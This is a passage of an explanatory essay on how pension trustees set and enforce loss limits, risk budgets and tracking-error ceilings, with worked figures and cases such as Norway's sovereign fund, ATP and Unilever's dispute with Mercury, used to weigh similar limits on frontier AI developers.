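# Trustee-style loss limits and risk budgets as a way to oversee frontier AI

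## What a loss limit is and what overseers need from one

A loss limit is a ceiling on how much of someone else's money an investment manager may lose or risk losing. Trustees, the people legally responsible for a pension fund or an endowment, write these limits into their agreements with the managers they hire. The manager still chooses which shares and bonds to buy, and the trustees can hold it to a specific number.

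Several researchers now want a similar limit for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Just as trustees tell a manager how much it may lose, a board or a regulator would tell an AI developer how much danger it may create. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, gives the example of requiring each company to keep its existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, below 1 percent a month. Whether anyone could use such a number the way trustees use theirs depends on what a limit does for the person who sets it.

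### The overseer's problem

An overseer is anyone who sets or checks a limit on another party's risk-taking, such as a trustee, board, regulator or outside auditor. Overseers either bear the losses themselves or represent the people who do. In a British defined benefit scheme, the employer promises a set pension, and its backing ultimately underwrites the investment risk, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Integrated risk management* (2015). In one of the document's illustrative cases, an employer had encouraged the trustees to invest riskily because this kept its contributions down. When markets did worse than expected, its contributions rose and its business plans suffered. An investment firm in such a case could lose a client.

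Overseers also know less than the people they oversee. The same guidance gives the example of trustees who ask their investment adviser to set up their risk framework because they lack the experience to do it. In *Budgeting and Monitoring the Risk of Defined Benefit Pension Funds*, the economist William Sharpe (2001) observed that pension funds typically get their main performance reports monthly, and that it can be very difficult to spot and control an outside manager who takes too much risk. Some funds collect daily data on every security their managers hold, but Sharpe called such systems complex and costly. Even with perfect data, trustees could not judge each trade, which is why they need a manager, so they set a loss limit instead.

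With AI, the public bears the loss but has no contract with the developer. The knowledge gap is at least as wide. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and has government bodies verify the companies' claims. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to struggle even to distinguish research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, partly because the company knows more and partly because most projects do some of both.

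One large difference is that trustees can take the money away, while the public has nothing to withdraw. An AI overseer's power therefore has to come from the law or from the company's own board, and it is not obvious who should hold that power. Experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

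### Limits, budgets, tolerances and thresholds

Writers on risk use its basic terms inconsistently. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, noted in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) that authors give "risk appetite", "risk tolerance" and "risk limits" slightly different meanings, and it dropped "risk tolerance" from its own terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists all three as other names for a risk threshold. The underlying concepts are still distinct, as an evening of poker can illustrate.

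Suppose a woman lends a friend $1,000 to play cards. She could lose $300 and still pay the rent, so $300 is her risk capacity. She is willing to lose $200, which is her risk tolerance (the Financial Stability Board would call it her risk appetite). She tells him to stop playing once he is down $200. This is a loss limit, a ceiling with a stated consequence. If he also wants to play roulette, she might allow him to lose $150 at cards and $50 at roulette. The $200 is then a risk budget, a total amount of permitted risk divided among the activities that use it up. She might also require him to phone her when he is down $100. This is a threshold, a level that triggers a required action, which may be much milder than stopping.

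She also needs a risk measure, a rule that reduces the evening's possible losses to one number. One such measure is the most he could lose. Another is the loss he has only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding, and a version of it, called value at risk, is standard in finance.

Sharpe works through a fund of $100 million with three managers, one each for cash, bonds and stocks. The fund settles on a mix whose yearly return, over and above the return on cash, has a standard deviation of about 12.8 percentage points. That figure expresses the fund's tolerance, with standard deviation as the risk measure. Dividing it up gives a result that a count of dollars would miss:

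| Manager | Share of the money | Share of the fund's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7% | 0% |
| Bonds | 30% | 14% |
| Stocks | 63% | 86% |

Risk here means variance, the square of the standard deviation. Each manager's share reflects how its returns move with the whole fund's, because the risks of separate managers do not add up to the fund's risk when their returns are correlated. Once the budget is set, the trustees check whether any manager strays from its share by more than a limit fixed beforehand. They could also set a lower threshold at which the manager has to explain the deviation. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Risk Budgeting*, from NCPERS, an association of American public pension funds, lists the steps in the same order, starting with objectives and risk tolerance, then the budget, then written rules on who is responsible for what.

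Outside finance, limits and thresholds are often used together, with the limit set at a higher level of risk. In the British nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In between, operators must cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The upper figure works as a limit and the lower one as a threshold.

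A monthly ceiling is also easy to mistake for a budget covering the whole period. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates the yearly risk from a steady monthly hazard, the chance of catastrophe in a given month if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe within a year. An overseer who would accept the monthly figure might well refuse the yearly one.

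### Losses after the fact and losses in prospect

The order to come home at $200 down is a limit on realised loss. Anyone can check it by counting chips, without understanding poker. But if the friend is $150 down, he can bet his remaining $850 on one hand without breaking the order. If he loses, the limit takes effect only after all the money is gone.

She could instead limit his estimated loss by forbidding any bet that leaves him with more than a one-in-twenty chance of finishing over $200 down. This rule applies before he puts money on the table, but it depends on an estimate of the odds, and he is best placed to make that estimate because he can see his cards.

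Trustees deal with both kinds. Sharpe bases any risk budget on a set of estimates, whether they come from past price changes or from a model of possible futures. These estimates stay reasonably accurate because ordinary investment losses are frequent. Each month's return can be compared with the forecast, which is known as backtesting, and these comparisons will eventually expose a manager whose model is too optimistic.

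The AI Futures Project rejects after-the-fact evaluation for AI catastrophes because one failure would be irreversible. That rules out a limit on realised catastrophe. Overseers could still limit the estimated risk of catastrophe, but they would have no past catastrophes to test the estimates against. They also couldn't base the limit on capacity, as a pension scheme can when it sets its tolerance below the largest shortfall the employer could make good. Nobody could compensate for human extinction, so the acceptable probability has to come from a moral and political judgement. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make it.

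An overseer who distrusts the estimates can cap something earlier in the causal chain that is easier to measure, or count smaller failures that recur. Both require some understanding of how AI companies work.

### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The frontier moves whenever a better model appears.

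Training produces a model by adjusting an enormous set of internal numbers until the model does well at predicting its data or completing its tasks. Developers don't program a model's abilities line by line, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. Deployment means putting the model to use, usually to serve customers. Developers also deploy models internally to help with the research that produces the next model.

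Both activities run on computing power, or "compute", which includes specialised chips and the data centres and electricity behind them. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. Gan cites earlier research showing that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Gan separates three uses that compete for the same chips: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer.

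In 2024 Koessler and colleagues thought the risks could largely stem from a few big decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. If so, the comparison with trustees would be weak, because an overseer could review each decision as it came up. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to judge a company's ongoing operation, including what its models do inside it. This seems closer to the situation in 2026, when models do a growing part of the research. An overseer is then in a trustee's position, facing more decisions than anyone outside could follow.

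### Five tests for a usable limit

A limit is worth having only if it makes up for what the overseer does not know. Five tests follow from that.

1. The overseer states it in advance. Otherwise the acceptable level tends to drift towards whatever the company has already done. Koessler and colleagues make a related point when they argue that fixed thresholds guard against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable.
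2. Outsiders can check it. The Financial Stability Board wants limits that are measurable, regularly monitored and not overly complicated, ambiguous or subjective, and it calls independent assessment of the whole framework critical. AI companies' published thresholds do badly here: Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report that they differ so much that third parties have trouble verifying whether a company has crossed one.
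3. The number is related to the harm. If it can stay flat while the danger grows, or climb while nothing gets worse, the overseer has bought a false reading and the developer has paid for it.
4. It is hard to game. Gaming means meeting the letter of a limit while the risk behind it stays or grows, and every limit creates a motive for it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn of companies that work around thresholds or definitions to lighten their regulatory burden.
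5. Someone enforces it. Without a consequence, a ceiling is only a statistic. Trustees can dismiss a manager or go to court, as those of the Unilever pension fund did.

The second and third tests conflict, which causes much of the difficulty with AI. Koessler and colleagues compare three candidate measures. Training compute is easy to measure but is a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capability is a better proxy but harder to measure. Risk itself is what everyone cares about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Gan reaches a similar conclusion by listing what a regulator would have to observe under each rule. To enforce minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, it would need to know how the company classifies its computing and what safety research it publishes. To enforce a ceiling on catastrophe, it would have to observe the hazard itself, as third parties assess it.

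### Four things an AI limit could cap

A cap on the probability of catastrophe most closely resembles the trustee's limit on estimated loss. The AI Futures Project's cap is 1 percent a month, and the risk is measured by a weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates.

Computing power is the second candidate. An overseer could cap the size of a training run, or the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates the second kind of cap with a company whose share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Checking compliance with that kind of cap would require regular reports of what a company uses its compute for, verified by outside auditors, as *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes (VCAD). The auditors would have to confirm that the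 computing they can see matches the report and that no other computing is hidden from them.

A limit on measured capability would be based on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers already publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a required safeguard or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds often leave out circumstances beyond the model, such as who might want to misuse it.

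The last candidate, counted failures in deployment, is the only one based on things that have already happened, so it is the nearest equivalent of a limit on realised loss. The data needed for such a limit is starting to accumulate. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). To turn the reports into a limit, someone would still have to decide what counts as one failure and how many are too many.

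## How trustees turn a risk measure into a limit

Trustees make a series of decisions before they set the risk limit in a manager's mandate, the written agreement under which the manager runs the money. They first decide how much the fund and its backers could afford to lose.

### How much loss the fund can bear

A company pension fund relies on the employer to cover shortfalls, so the trustees need to look at the employer's accounts as well as their own. *Integrated risk management for defined benefit pension schemes* (2017), a guide by a working party of British actuaries, suggests monitoring the scheme's funding alongside a measure of what the employer can afford, such as profit before tax. If a $500 million fund loses $15 million, an employer that earns $200 million a year can cover the loss with little difficulty, but one that earns $5 million may have to make extra contributions for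 years.

A government treasury backs a sovereign fund. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's petroleum revenue abroad. The Norwegian government estimates that transfers from the fund will finance about 27 percent of the 2026 central budget, so a crash would affect public spending. In a normal year the government plans to withdraw well under the fund's expected real return of 3 percent, which leaves room to withdraw more in a bad year.

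Trustees use up most of this capacity when they choose a benchmark, the index or mix of indices against which they will judge the manager. Norway's benchmark is 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds. This mix is the main source of the fund's market risk, according to *Risk management* by Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the country's central bank that runs the fund. Suppose a benchmark's yearly return has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the manager's departures from that return have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and are unrelated to the market's movements, the total standard deviation rises only to about 12.2 points.

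Trustees limit departures from the benchmark separately because the manager chooses them. If the benchmark falls 20 percent and the fund falls 23 percent, the manager is responsible for the extra 3 percentage points. An AI regulator would struggle to do the same subtraction, since nobody publishes an index of how much danger a sensibly run developer would create.

### Three measures and what they miss

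Tracking error is the standard deviation of the gap between the manager's return and the benchmark's. Write d for the gap in one year, d̄ for its average and n for the number of years:

TE = √[ Σ(d − d̄)² / (n − 1) ]

A manager who finishes 2 points ahead of the benchmark, then 1 behind, 3 ahead and level has an average gap of 1 point and a tracking error of about 1.8. Trustees can calculate this only after the fact. To limit risk in advance, they need an expected tracking error, which a statistical model estimates from the manager's current holdings and those securities' past price movements.

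Tracking error measures how much the gap between a manager's return and the benchmark's varies around its average, so a manager who trails the benchmark by exactly 2 points every year has a tracking error of zero. Good surprises raise the figure as much as bad ones. Tracking error is also a better guide to ordinary years than to terrible ones.

Value at risk concentrates on the bad outcomes. If L is the loss over the period, then VaR at confidence level c is the figure for which

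P(L > VaR) = 1 − c

A manager with a 95 percent VaR of $15 million has a 5 percent chance of losing more than $15 million. If returns follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes VaR = zσ − μ, where z is 1.645 at 95 percent confidence and 2.326 at 99 percent. The size of losses beyond the VaR threshold doesn't affect the result, so managers can game the measure. Two managers may each have a 5 percent chance of losing more than 3 percent, even if one would lose 3.5 percent in its bad years and the other 30 percent.

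Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond the line:

ES = E[ L | L > VaR ]

For normal returns, expected shortfall is kσ − μ, where k is 2.06 at 95 percent confidence, 2.34 at 97.5 percent and 2.67 at 99 percent. By this measure, the manager who might lose 30 percent has a far larger figure than the other one. It is hard to find enough data to estimate it. Twenty years of monthly returns make 240 observations, and the worst 1 percent is two or three months. An estimate from so few months depends heavily on which crises fell within that period.

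The trustees also have to choose a horizon. If one period's results are independent of the next, the expected gain grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A manager who expects to beat the benchmark by 1 point a year, with a tracking error of 2.43 points, has about a 34 percent chance of being behind after one year and about a 10 percent chance after ten. Trustees who judge this manager on annual results will see a failure about one year in three, even though the manager is as good as they hoped.

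A ten-year horizon is fairer to the manager, but it is too long to help stop a loss in progress, so many funds use several horizons. The policy of Alberta's Public Service Pension Plan (PSPP, 2025) sets objectives over periods such as three to five years and ten to twenty years. The plan also manages risk over periods of up to a year, because a bad short-term result can damage the longer-term objectives.

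### A mandate worked through

Return to the $500 million fund. Its trustees want to beat the benchmark by 1 percent, and they accept a 5 percent chance of falling more than 3 percent below it in a year, which would be $15 million. Three percent below the benchmark is 4 points below the result they expect. Under a normal distribution, 5 percent of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The tracking error may therefore be at most

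4 / 1.645 = 2.43 percent

This is the fund's total budget for departing from the benchmark. It depends on the hoped-for 1 percent of outperformance. If the managers have no skill and the expected gain is zero, a tracking error of 2.43 percent gives an 11 percent chance of falling more than 3 percent behind. That is more than twice the risk the trustees agreed to, even though the managers would be within their limit. Cautious trustees could assume no skill and set the limit at 3/1.645, or 1.82 percent.

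Now suppose the trustees hire two managers and give each half the money. With weights w, tracking errors σ and a correlation ρ between the two managers' departures from the benchmark, the fund's tracking error follows from

σ²(fund) = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2ρw₁w₂σ₁σ₂

If each manager runs half the fund with the same tracking error σ, this simplifies to σ(fund) = σ√[(1 + ρ)/2]. If the managers' bets are independent, ρ is zero and the fund's tracking error is each manager's divided by √2. Each manager may then run a tracking error of 2.43 × √2, or 3.44 percent, which is well above the fund's limit. Each manager's limit can be higher because one manager's bad year will often coincide with the other's good one.

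If both managers have decided that the same bank shares are cheap, it disappears:

| | Independent bets (ρ = 0) | Partly shared bets (ρ = 0.5) | Identical bets (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each manager's tracking error | 3.44% | 3.44% | 3.44% |
| The fund's tracking error | 2.43% | 2.98% | 3.44% |
| Chance of falling more than 3% below the benchmark | 5% | 9% | 12% |
| Shortfall with a 5% chance of something worse | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
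| Average shortfall in the worst 5% of years | 4.0% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

In every column each manager is within its limit and can truthfully report so. Only in the first is the fund within its own.

The trustees could avoid the problem by limiting each manager's tracking error to 2.43 percent, which keeps the fund within its budget at any correlation. If the bets turn out to be independent, though, the fund's tracking error is only 1.72 percent and nearly 30 percent of the budget goes unused. Assuming that outperformance rises in proportion to risk, the expected gain drops from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent. Alternatively, the trustees could estimate the correlation and keep checking it. They or someone working for them would have to combine the two managers' holdings to do this, because neither manager sees the other's portfolio.

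Correlation has the opposite effect when a single failure is enough to cause the harm. Suppose a regulator held each of five AI developers to a 1 percent monthly chance of causing a catastrophe. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given month would be about 4.9 percent. If they could only fail together, it would be 1 percent. In both settings, limits on each party don't determine the total risk, so an overseer who cares about the total has to limit it too.

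### When the parts of a budget fall together

ATP, a Danish scheme with 5.8 million members, has tried a divided risk budget on a large scale. It promises a guaranteed pension for life and keeps enough in bonds and similar instruments to pay it. It takes risks with a separate investment portfolio in the hope of raising pensions. In a 2021 paper for the Danish parliament, ATP described how its board divides that portfolio's risk among four factors: 35 percent to shares, 35 percent to interest rates, 15 percent to inflation and 15 percent to everything else. The plan assumed that the four would rarely lose money at the same time.

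In 2022 bonds and shares both fell, and the portfolio lost 40.9 percent, as the trade publication Top1000funds.com reported in *ATP returns hit again by large allocation to bonds* (2024). The loss was a smaller share of the total invested, because ATP calculates returns against its reserves and had been investing more than two and a half times that amount, using money and derivatives from the rest of the fund. In kroner, the loss was 64.5 billion before tax, according to ATP's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*. The reserves fell from 159.5 billion to 99.6 billion over the year but stayed above zero, so ATP could still cover the guaranteed pensions.

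Critics such as the Copenhagen finance professor Jesper Rangvid have questioned the strategy. ATP's chief executive, Martin Præstegaard, has defended it as the best way to earn the return the scheme needs, and the portfolio has returned an average of 10.4 percent a year since 2008. One terrible year showed how much of the plan's safety came from an assumed correlation, though it does not refute a plan meant to last for decades. In 2025 ATP set up an outside group of experts to review the strategy.

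### What goes into the mandate

Norway publishes the mandates for its sovereign wealth fund in unusual detail. The Ministry of Finance gives a mandate to Norges Bank, and the bank's executive board gives a stricter one to the fund's chief executive. The chief executive must then issue a formal mandate for every portfolio, including those run by outside firms, that lists permitted investments and sets risk limits. Outside firms held 111 mandates covering about 5 percent of the fund at the end of 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report*. No single firm may run more than 0.5 percent of the fund.

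The best-known limit is in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2010), last amended in November 2025. Norges Bank must aim to keep the expected tracking error of the Government Pension Fund Global at or below 1.25 percentage points. Norges Bank Investment Management expects the return of a fund at that limit to differ from its benchmark's by more than 1.25 points in only one year out of three. The fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner at the end of 2025, so 1.25 percent of it was about 266 billion.

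The model behind the estimate matters as much as the ceiling, because a manager who could change the model at will could change the estimate. Under the ministry's mandate, Norges Bank chooses the method and the ministry must approve it. If the bank changes how it calculates the risk or return it reports, it must explain why, disclose the effect and publish figures under the old method for two more years. Smaller funds could copy this rule at very little cost.

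The ministry also requires the bank's board to add limits for risks that experience shows tracking error captures poorly. These limits cover borrowing, liquidity, exposure to any one trading partner, the minimum overlap between the portfolio and the benchmark, and rare, large shortfalls. Under Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, the expected shortfall of the fund's return relative to the benchmark, at 97.5 percent confidence over a year, should not exceed 3.75 percent.

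By the multipliers above, a fund at the 1.25-point ceiling would have an expected shortfall of about 2.9 percent if returns were normal and the managers had no skill. That is below the tail limit, which would bind first only if extreme results were more common than a normal distribution implies, the case it is meant to cover. At the end of 2025 the fund had an expected tracking error of 0.37 points, which under a normal distribution implies an expected shortfall of about 0.9 percent. The reported figure was 1.0 percent, and rounding or a difference in method could explain the gap.

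Both figures are less than a third of their ceilings. A ceiling that far above actual risk has little effect on daily decisions and doesn't show how much risk the owner wants. Some funds state both an expected level and a ceiling. FCLTGlobal's *Danish pension fund walks the walk on long-term risk strategy* quotes a sample policy in which a fund expects active risk, another name for tracking error, to average 4 percent and not exceed 8. This lets trustees question a manager who charges for active management but closely follows the benchmark, as well as one who exceeds the limit.

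The Norwegian government's *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global* argues that unlisted investments, which have no market price, are much harder to manage within a fairly narrow tracking-error limit. The benchmark consists of shares and bonds, so any office building the fund buys is a departure from it. IPE, a pensions magazine, reports that the ceiling rose from 1 point to 1.25 in 2016, and quotes the ministry as naming real estate and unlisted infrastructure as the largest contributors to recent deviations. Property and infrastructure lowered the fund's return relative to the benchmark by about 0.39 points a year from 2023 to 2025. A steady shortfall of that kind adds almost nothing to tracking error, for the same reason that the manager who always trails by 2 points has a tracking error of zero.

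### Reports, breaches and who decides

Norges Bank must publish how much of each limit it is using every six months. Once a year it breaks down its use of the tracking-error and tail limits by investment strategy. Ministry officials meet the bank at least quarterly, with the head of the board's audit committee present. Before each meeting, the officials set the agenda and decide what data they want.

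If the fund goes over a limit, the bank must promptly assess how to get back under it in a suitable and cost-effective way, and must inform the ministry if the breach is material. The rule on breaches sets no deadline or penalty and does not require an automatic sale.

Expected tracking error rises when markets become turbulent, even if the manager has not made a single trade. A fund at 1 percentage point would go to 2 if the volatility of its positions relative to the benchmark doubled. A rule that forced it back to 1.25 at once would make it sell during a panic, when prices are low and many others are selling too. While Norges Bank's tail limit was still being prepared, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance reported that the bank wanted the limit to bind in normal markets, but that in very volatile ones the bank would have to decide explicitly whether a breach should change the portfolio. The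 fund's chief executive must now recommend what to do in such a case, and the board decides.

This means the limit is weakest when losses are most likely. That is probably the right choice for a long-horizon fund backed by a treasury, since prices have usually recovered, but it would be a strange choice for a harm that cannot be reversed.

ATP takes the stricter approach. Under the rule it described in 2021, its three-month expected shortfall, at 99 percent confidence, must always stay below half its reserves, so the limit shrinks as the scheme loses money. Based on the reserves in its accounts, the limit would have been about 80 billion kroner at the end of 2021 and 50 billion a year later. If the board has kept the rule, the limit was about 58 billion at the end of 2025. ATP cuts risk when it becomes too large for the reserves, so it has to hold many investments that it can sell quickly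 without moving the market.

Even this rule did not prevent the losses of 2022, and it was not designed to. It limits the estimated loss over the next three months, then starts again from whatever reserves are left, so several bad quarters can follow one another without breaking it.

Folketrygdfondet manages Norway's smaller state fund, the Government Pension Fund Norway. In 2017 Folketrygdfondet's board adopted a tail limit with the same measure and confidence level as the global fund's, but set it at 9 percentage points, so adopting a common measure evidently doesn't settle how much risk to allow.

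| Fund | Limit | Who sets it | Who watches it | What a breach requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Pension Fund Global | Expected tracking error of at most 1.25 points | Ministry of Finance | Norges Bank measures it; the ministry approves the method and gets regular reports | The bank assesses how to return within the limit and informs the ministry if the breach is material |
| Government Pension Fund Global | Expected shortfall against the benchmark (97.5%, one year) of at most 3.75% | Norges Bank's executive board | The fund's chief executive, by a method the board approves | The chief executive notifies the board, which decides what to do in extreme markets |
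| Government Pension Fund Norway (2017) | Expected shortfall against the benchmark (97.5%, one year) of at most 9 points | Folketrygdfondet's board | The chief executive, who presents the method to the board | The chief executive informs the board when extreme markets threaten the limit |
| ATP (2021) | Expected shortfall (99%, three months) below half the reserves | ATP's board | ATP itself | ATP reduces risk |

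In all four rows, the institution that takes the risk also calculates the number. The owner or board relies on approving or seeing the method, reading the reports and asking questions. This works only if someone on the owner's or board's side understands the answers.

### The governance budget

Actuaries and pension consultants use the term "governance budget" for the time, skill and money that a board can devote to oversight. Every limit uses some of it. Suppose a board of part-time trustees meets four times a year and spends an hour and a half of each meeting on investments, or six hours a year. If it oversees ten managers with five limits each, it has about seven minutes a year for each limit, including any time the trustees need to review what the limit means.

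Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, had 678 employees at the end of 2025 and publishes around fifty separate limits with the current figure beside each one. A small charity's endowment that adopted the same list would not have the staff to check whether its manager was complying with it.

The British actuaries' guide recommends that advisers carry out an analysis only if it will materially affect a decision. Trustees on a tight budget should ask whether the extra insight is worth more than the other work it would displace, and smaller schemes may be unable to afford models built around their own circumstances. The guide also treats the choice of tool as less important than the discussion in which trustees and employer agree on what they will accept and what they will do if things go badly.

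Trustees can hire experts, but they then have to oversee them. The guide suggests appointing one person to coordinate the advisers, and warns that an adviser in that role has an incentive to create more work. An adviser who designs the limits, calculates the figures and explains them to the board is doing much of the trustees' job of oversight, but the trustees are still legally responsible.

A board with little time is usually better off with a few crude limits. Alberta's plan lets its investment manager, AIMCo, choose the mix of assets within ranges set by the plan's board. Norway similarly requires shares to make up between 60 and 80 percent of its global fund, and at the end of 2025 they made up 71.2 percent. Any trustee can check a range like that against a list of holdings. Such a limit is less closely tied to the harm than a limit on expected shortfall, because a portfolio with 70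 percent in shares can be safe or reckless depending on the shares. But the trustees will notice if the manager breaks it, and they can debate it without a statistician's help.

A board can use more demanding risk measures as its skill grows, provided it is honest about how skilled it is. Every year, Norges Bank's executive board must evaluate its own work and competence in managing the fund and send the result to the ministry.

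## Checking a limit and acting on a breach: backtests and the Unilever case

An overseer who lets a manager calculate its own risk can still compare the estimates with the losses that follow. Bank supervisors have a fixed procedure for this. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, allows banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to cover trading losses. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before anyone else's does. Banks prefer not to hold more of it than required, so they have a motive to understate their risk.

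### Counting the bad days

Suppose a bank reports that its one-day VaR at 99 percent confidence is $10 million. If the model is right, the bank will lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors call such a day an exception. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 trading days, which is about a year.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) puts a bank with up to four exceptions in the green zone, one with five to nine in the yellow zone (now called amber) and one with ten or more in the red. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. Under the current rules, in the committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank multiplies its modelled risk by 1.5 in the green zone, 1.7 to 1.92 in the yellow and 2 in the red. A bank with a modelled figure of $100 million would need about $150 million of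 capital if it had four exceptions and $200 million if it had ten. In the red zone the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model.

The committee wrote in 1996 that it had no interest in penalising banks for bad luck, so a bank in the yellow zone could argue against the increase. But the burden of proof was on the bank to show that its model was sound.

Much of the procedure concerns what counts as a loss. Fees from customers could hide trading losses, and trades made during the day could produce losses the model isn't designed to predict. Banks therefore run the comparison twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions. The larger count of exceptions applies. A day for which a bank cannot produce the figures also counts as an exception, so missing data cannot lower the count.

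### How often the test is wrong

If a bank's losses exceed its VaR with probability p each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probabilities below follow from the figures in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. "Coverage" is the share of days on which the loss really does stay within the VaR.

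| True coverage | Exceptions expected | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model falls outside the green zone about 11 percent of the time. A model with true coverage of 98 percent, which produces twice as many exceptions as it should, stays in the green zone about 44 percent of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other, so the committee rejected a single pass mark.

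More data would help. Over four years, or 1,000 days, an accurate model should produce 10 exceptions and the 98 percent model should produce 20. If the supervisor used the committee's method to set the green boundary for that period, the 98 percent model would stay green only about 10 percent of the time. But the supervisor would have to wait four years for the result, and the bank would probably have changed its model by then.

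Trustees who set an annual limit have far less data to check it against. Suppose one manager has a one-in-twenty chance of breaking the limit each year, and another has a one-in-six chance. Over ten independent years, the first has a 40 percent chance of at least one breach, and the second has a 16 percent chance of none. A decade of results could therefore make the safer manager look riskier.

A backtest also works only if everyone survives the losses it counts, so it can't be used for AI catastrophes. A bank with three exceptions is still trading on day 250, and its supervisor can ask for a better model. The basic count ignores the size of each loss, so a bank could in principle lose everything in one exception and still finish in the green zone, although the committee tells supervisors to worry more about exceptions far beyond the VaR.

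### The Unilever mandate

When a limit produces only one result a year, a breach is likely to lead to a dispute about what it means. Unilever's British pension fund and Mercury Asset Management had such a dispute in the High Court in London.

Mercury had managed money for the Unilever Superannuation Fund since 1987. Mark Tapley, who advised Unilever in the case, recalled in IPE that the original instructions were to maximise long-term returns at the level of risk normal for a balanced fund. After a long review, the fund negotiated a new agreement that took effect at the start of 1997. It covered about £1 billion, of which £600 million was in British shares.

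The new agreement contained the two figures from the previous section's worked mandate. Mercury was to aim for a return 1 percent above its benchmark, measured over at least three years. "In normal circumstances", its return would not be expected to fall more than 3 percent below the benchmark in any four successive quarters, according to a 2002 briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith, published by Mondaq.

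Alistair Lennard, who ran the British shares, had bet heavily on industrial companies and against financial ones. According to the trustees, industrial companies were then the worst-performing sector and financial companies the best. The returns for each period come from *In Depth* (2001), an article in the American pensions publication PLANSPONSOR, and the last row compounds them.

| Period | Mercury's portfolio | Benchmark | Gap |
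|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9.9% | 17.8% | 7.9 points |
| January to March 1998 | 9.8% | 11.2% | 1.4 points |
| All fifteen months | 20.7% | 31.0% | 10.3 points |

The commonly quoted shortfall is 10.5 percent, and rounding could explain the small difference from 10.3. Euromoney's *Fund management* gave 10.5 percent as Mercury's "tracking error" in 1997, which is wrong about both the year and the term. Other reports compare it with the 3 percent limit without mentioning that the limit covered twelve months and the shortfall fifteen. In 1997 alone, the shortfall was 7.9 percent, still a clear breach of the limit.

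The trustees dismissed Mercury in March 1998. The portfolio had grown by 20.65 percent, or around £200 million, according to The Irish Times' *Merrill faces Stg£130m Unilever pension fight*, but the trustees argued that it would have grown by another £110 million if Mercury had followed the guidelines. They sued for £130 million. Merrill Lynch, the American bank that had bought Mercury in late 1997, denied negligence and counterclaimed for £580,000 in unpaid fees. The trial began on 15 October 2001.

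### A limit or an aim

The trustees did not claim that Mercury had guaranteed the 3 percent. Merrill maintained that the figure was a target, not a guarantee or a stop-loss, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Landmark Pension Suit Looms*. The judge, Mr Justice Colman, suggested during the trial that the targets were "nebulous", and Hugh Stirk, a former trustee, accepted that the obligation was unclear.

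The trustees treated the 3 percent as an instruction about how to build the portfolio. They argued that a competent manager who had agreed to it would have chosen a mix of shares that made such a shortfall unlikely. The agreement also required Mercury to exercise the highest standards of care and expertise. In the trustees' view, Mercury was at fault for the risks it took, and the shortfall was evidence of those risks.

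The agreement did not specify how unlikely the shortfall had to be. *Performance Targets Questioned in Unilever Suit* (Klein, 2001) reported that Unilever's lawyers wanted 95 percent certainty, meaning a breach in no more than one year in twenty. Peter Stanyer, Mercury's head of risk control, testified that Mercury had followed the industry standard of no more than one year in six.

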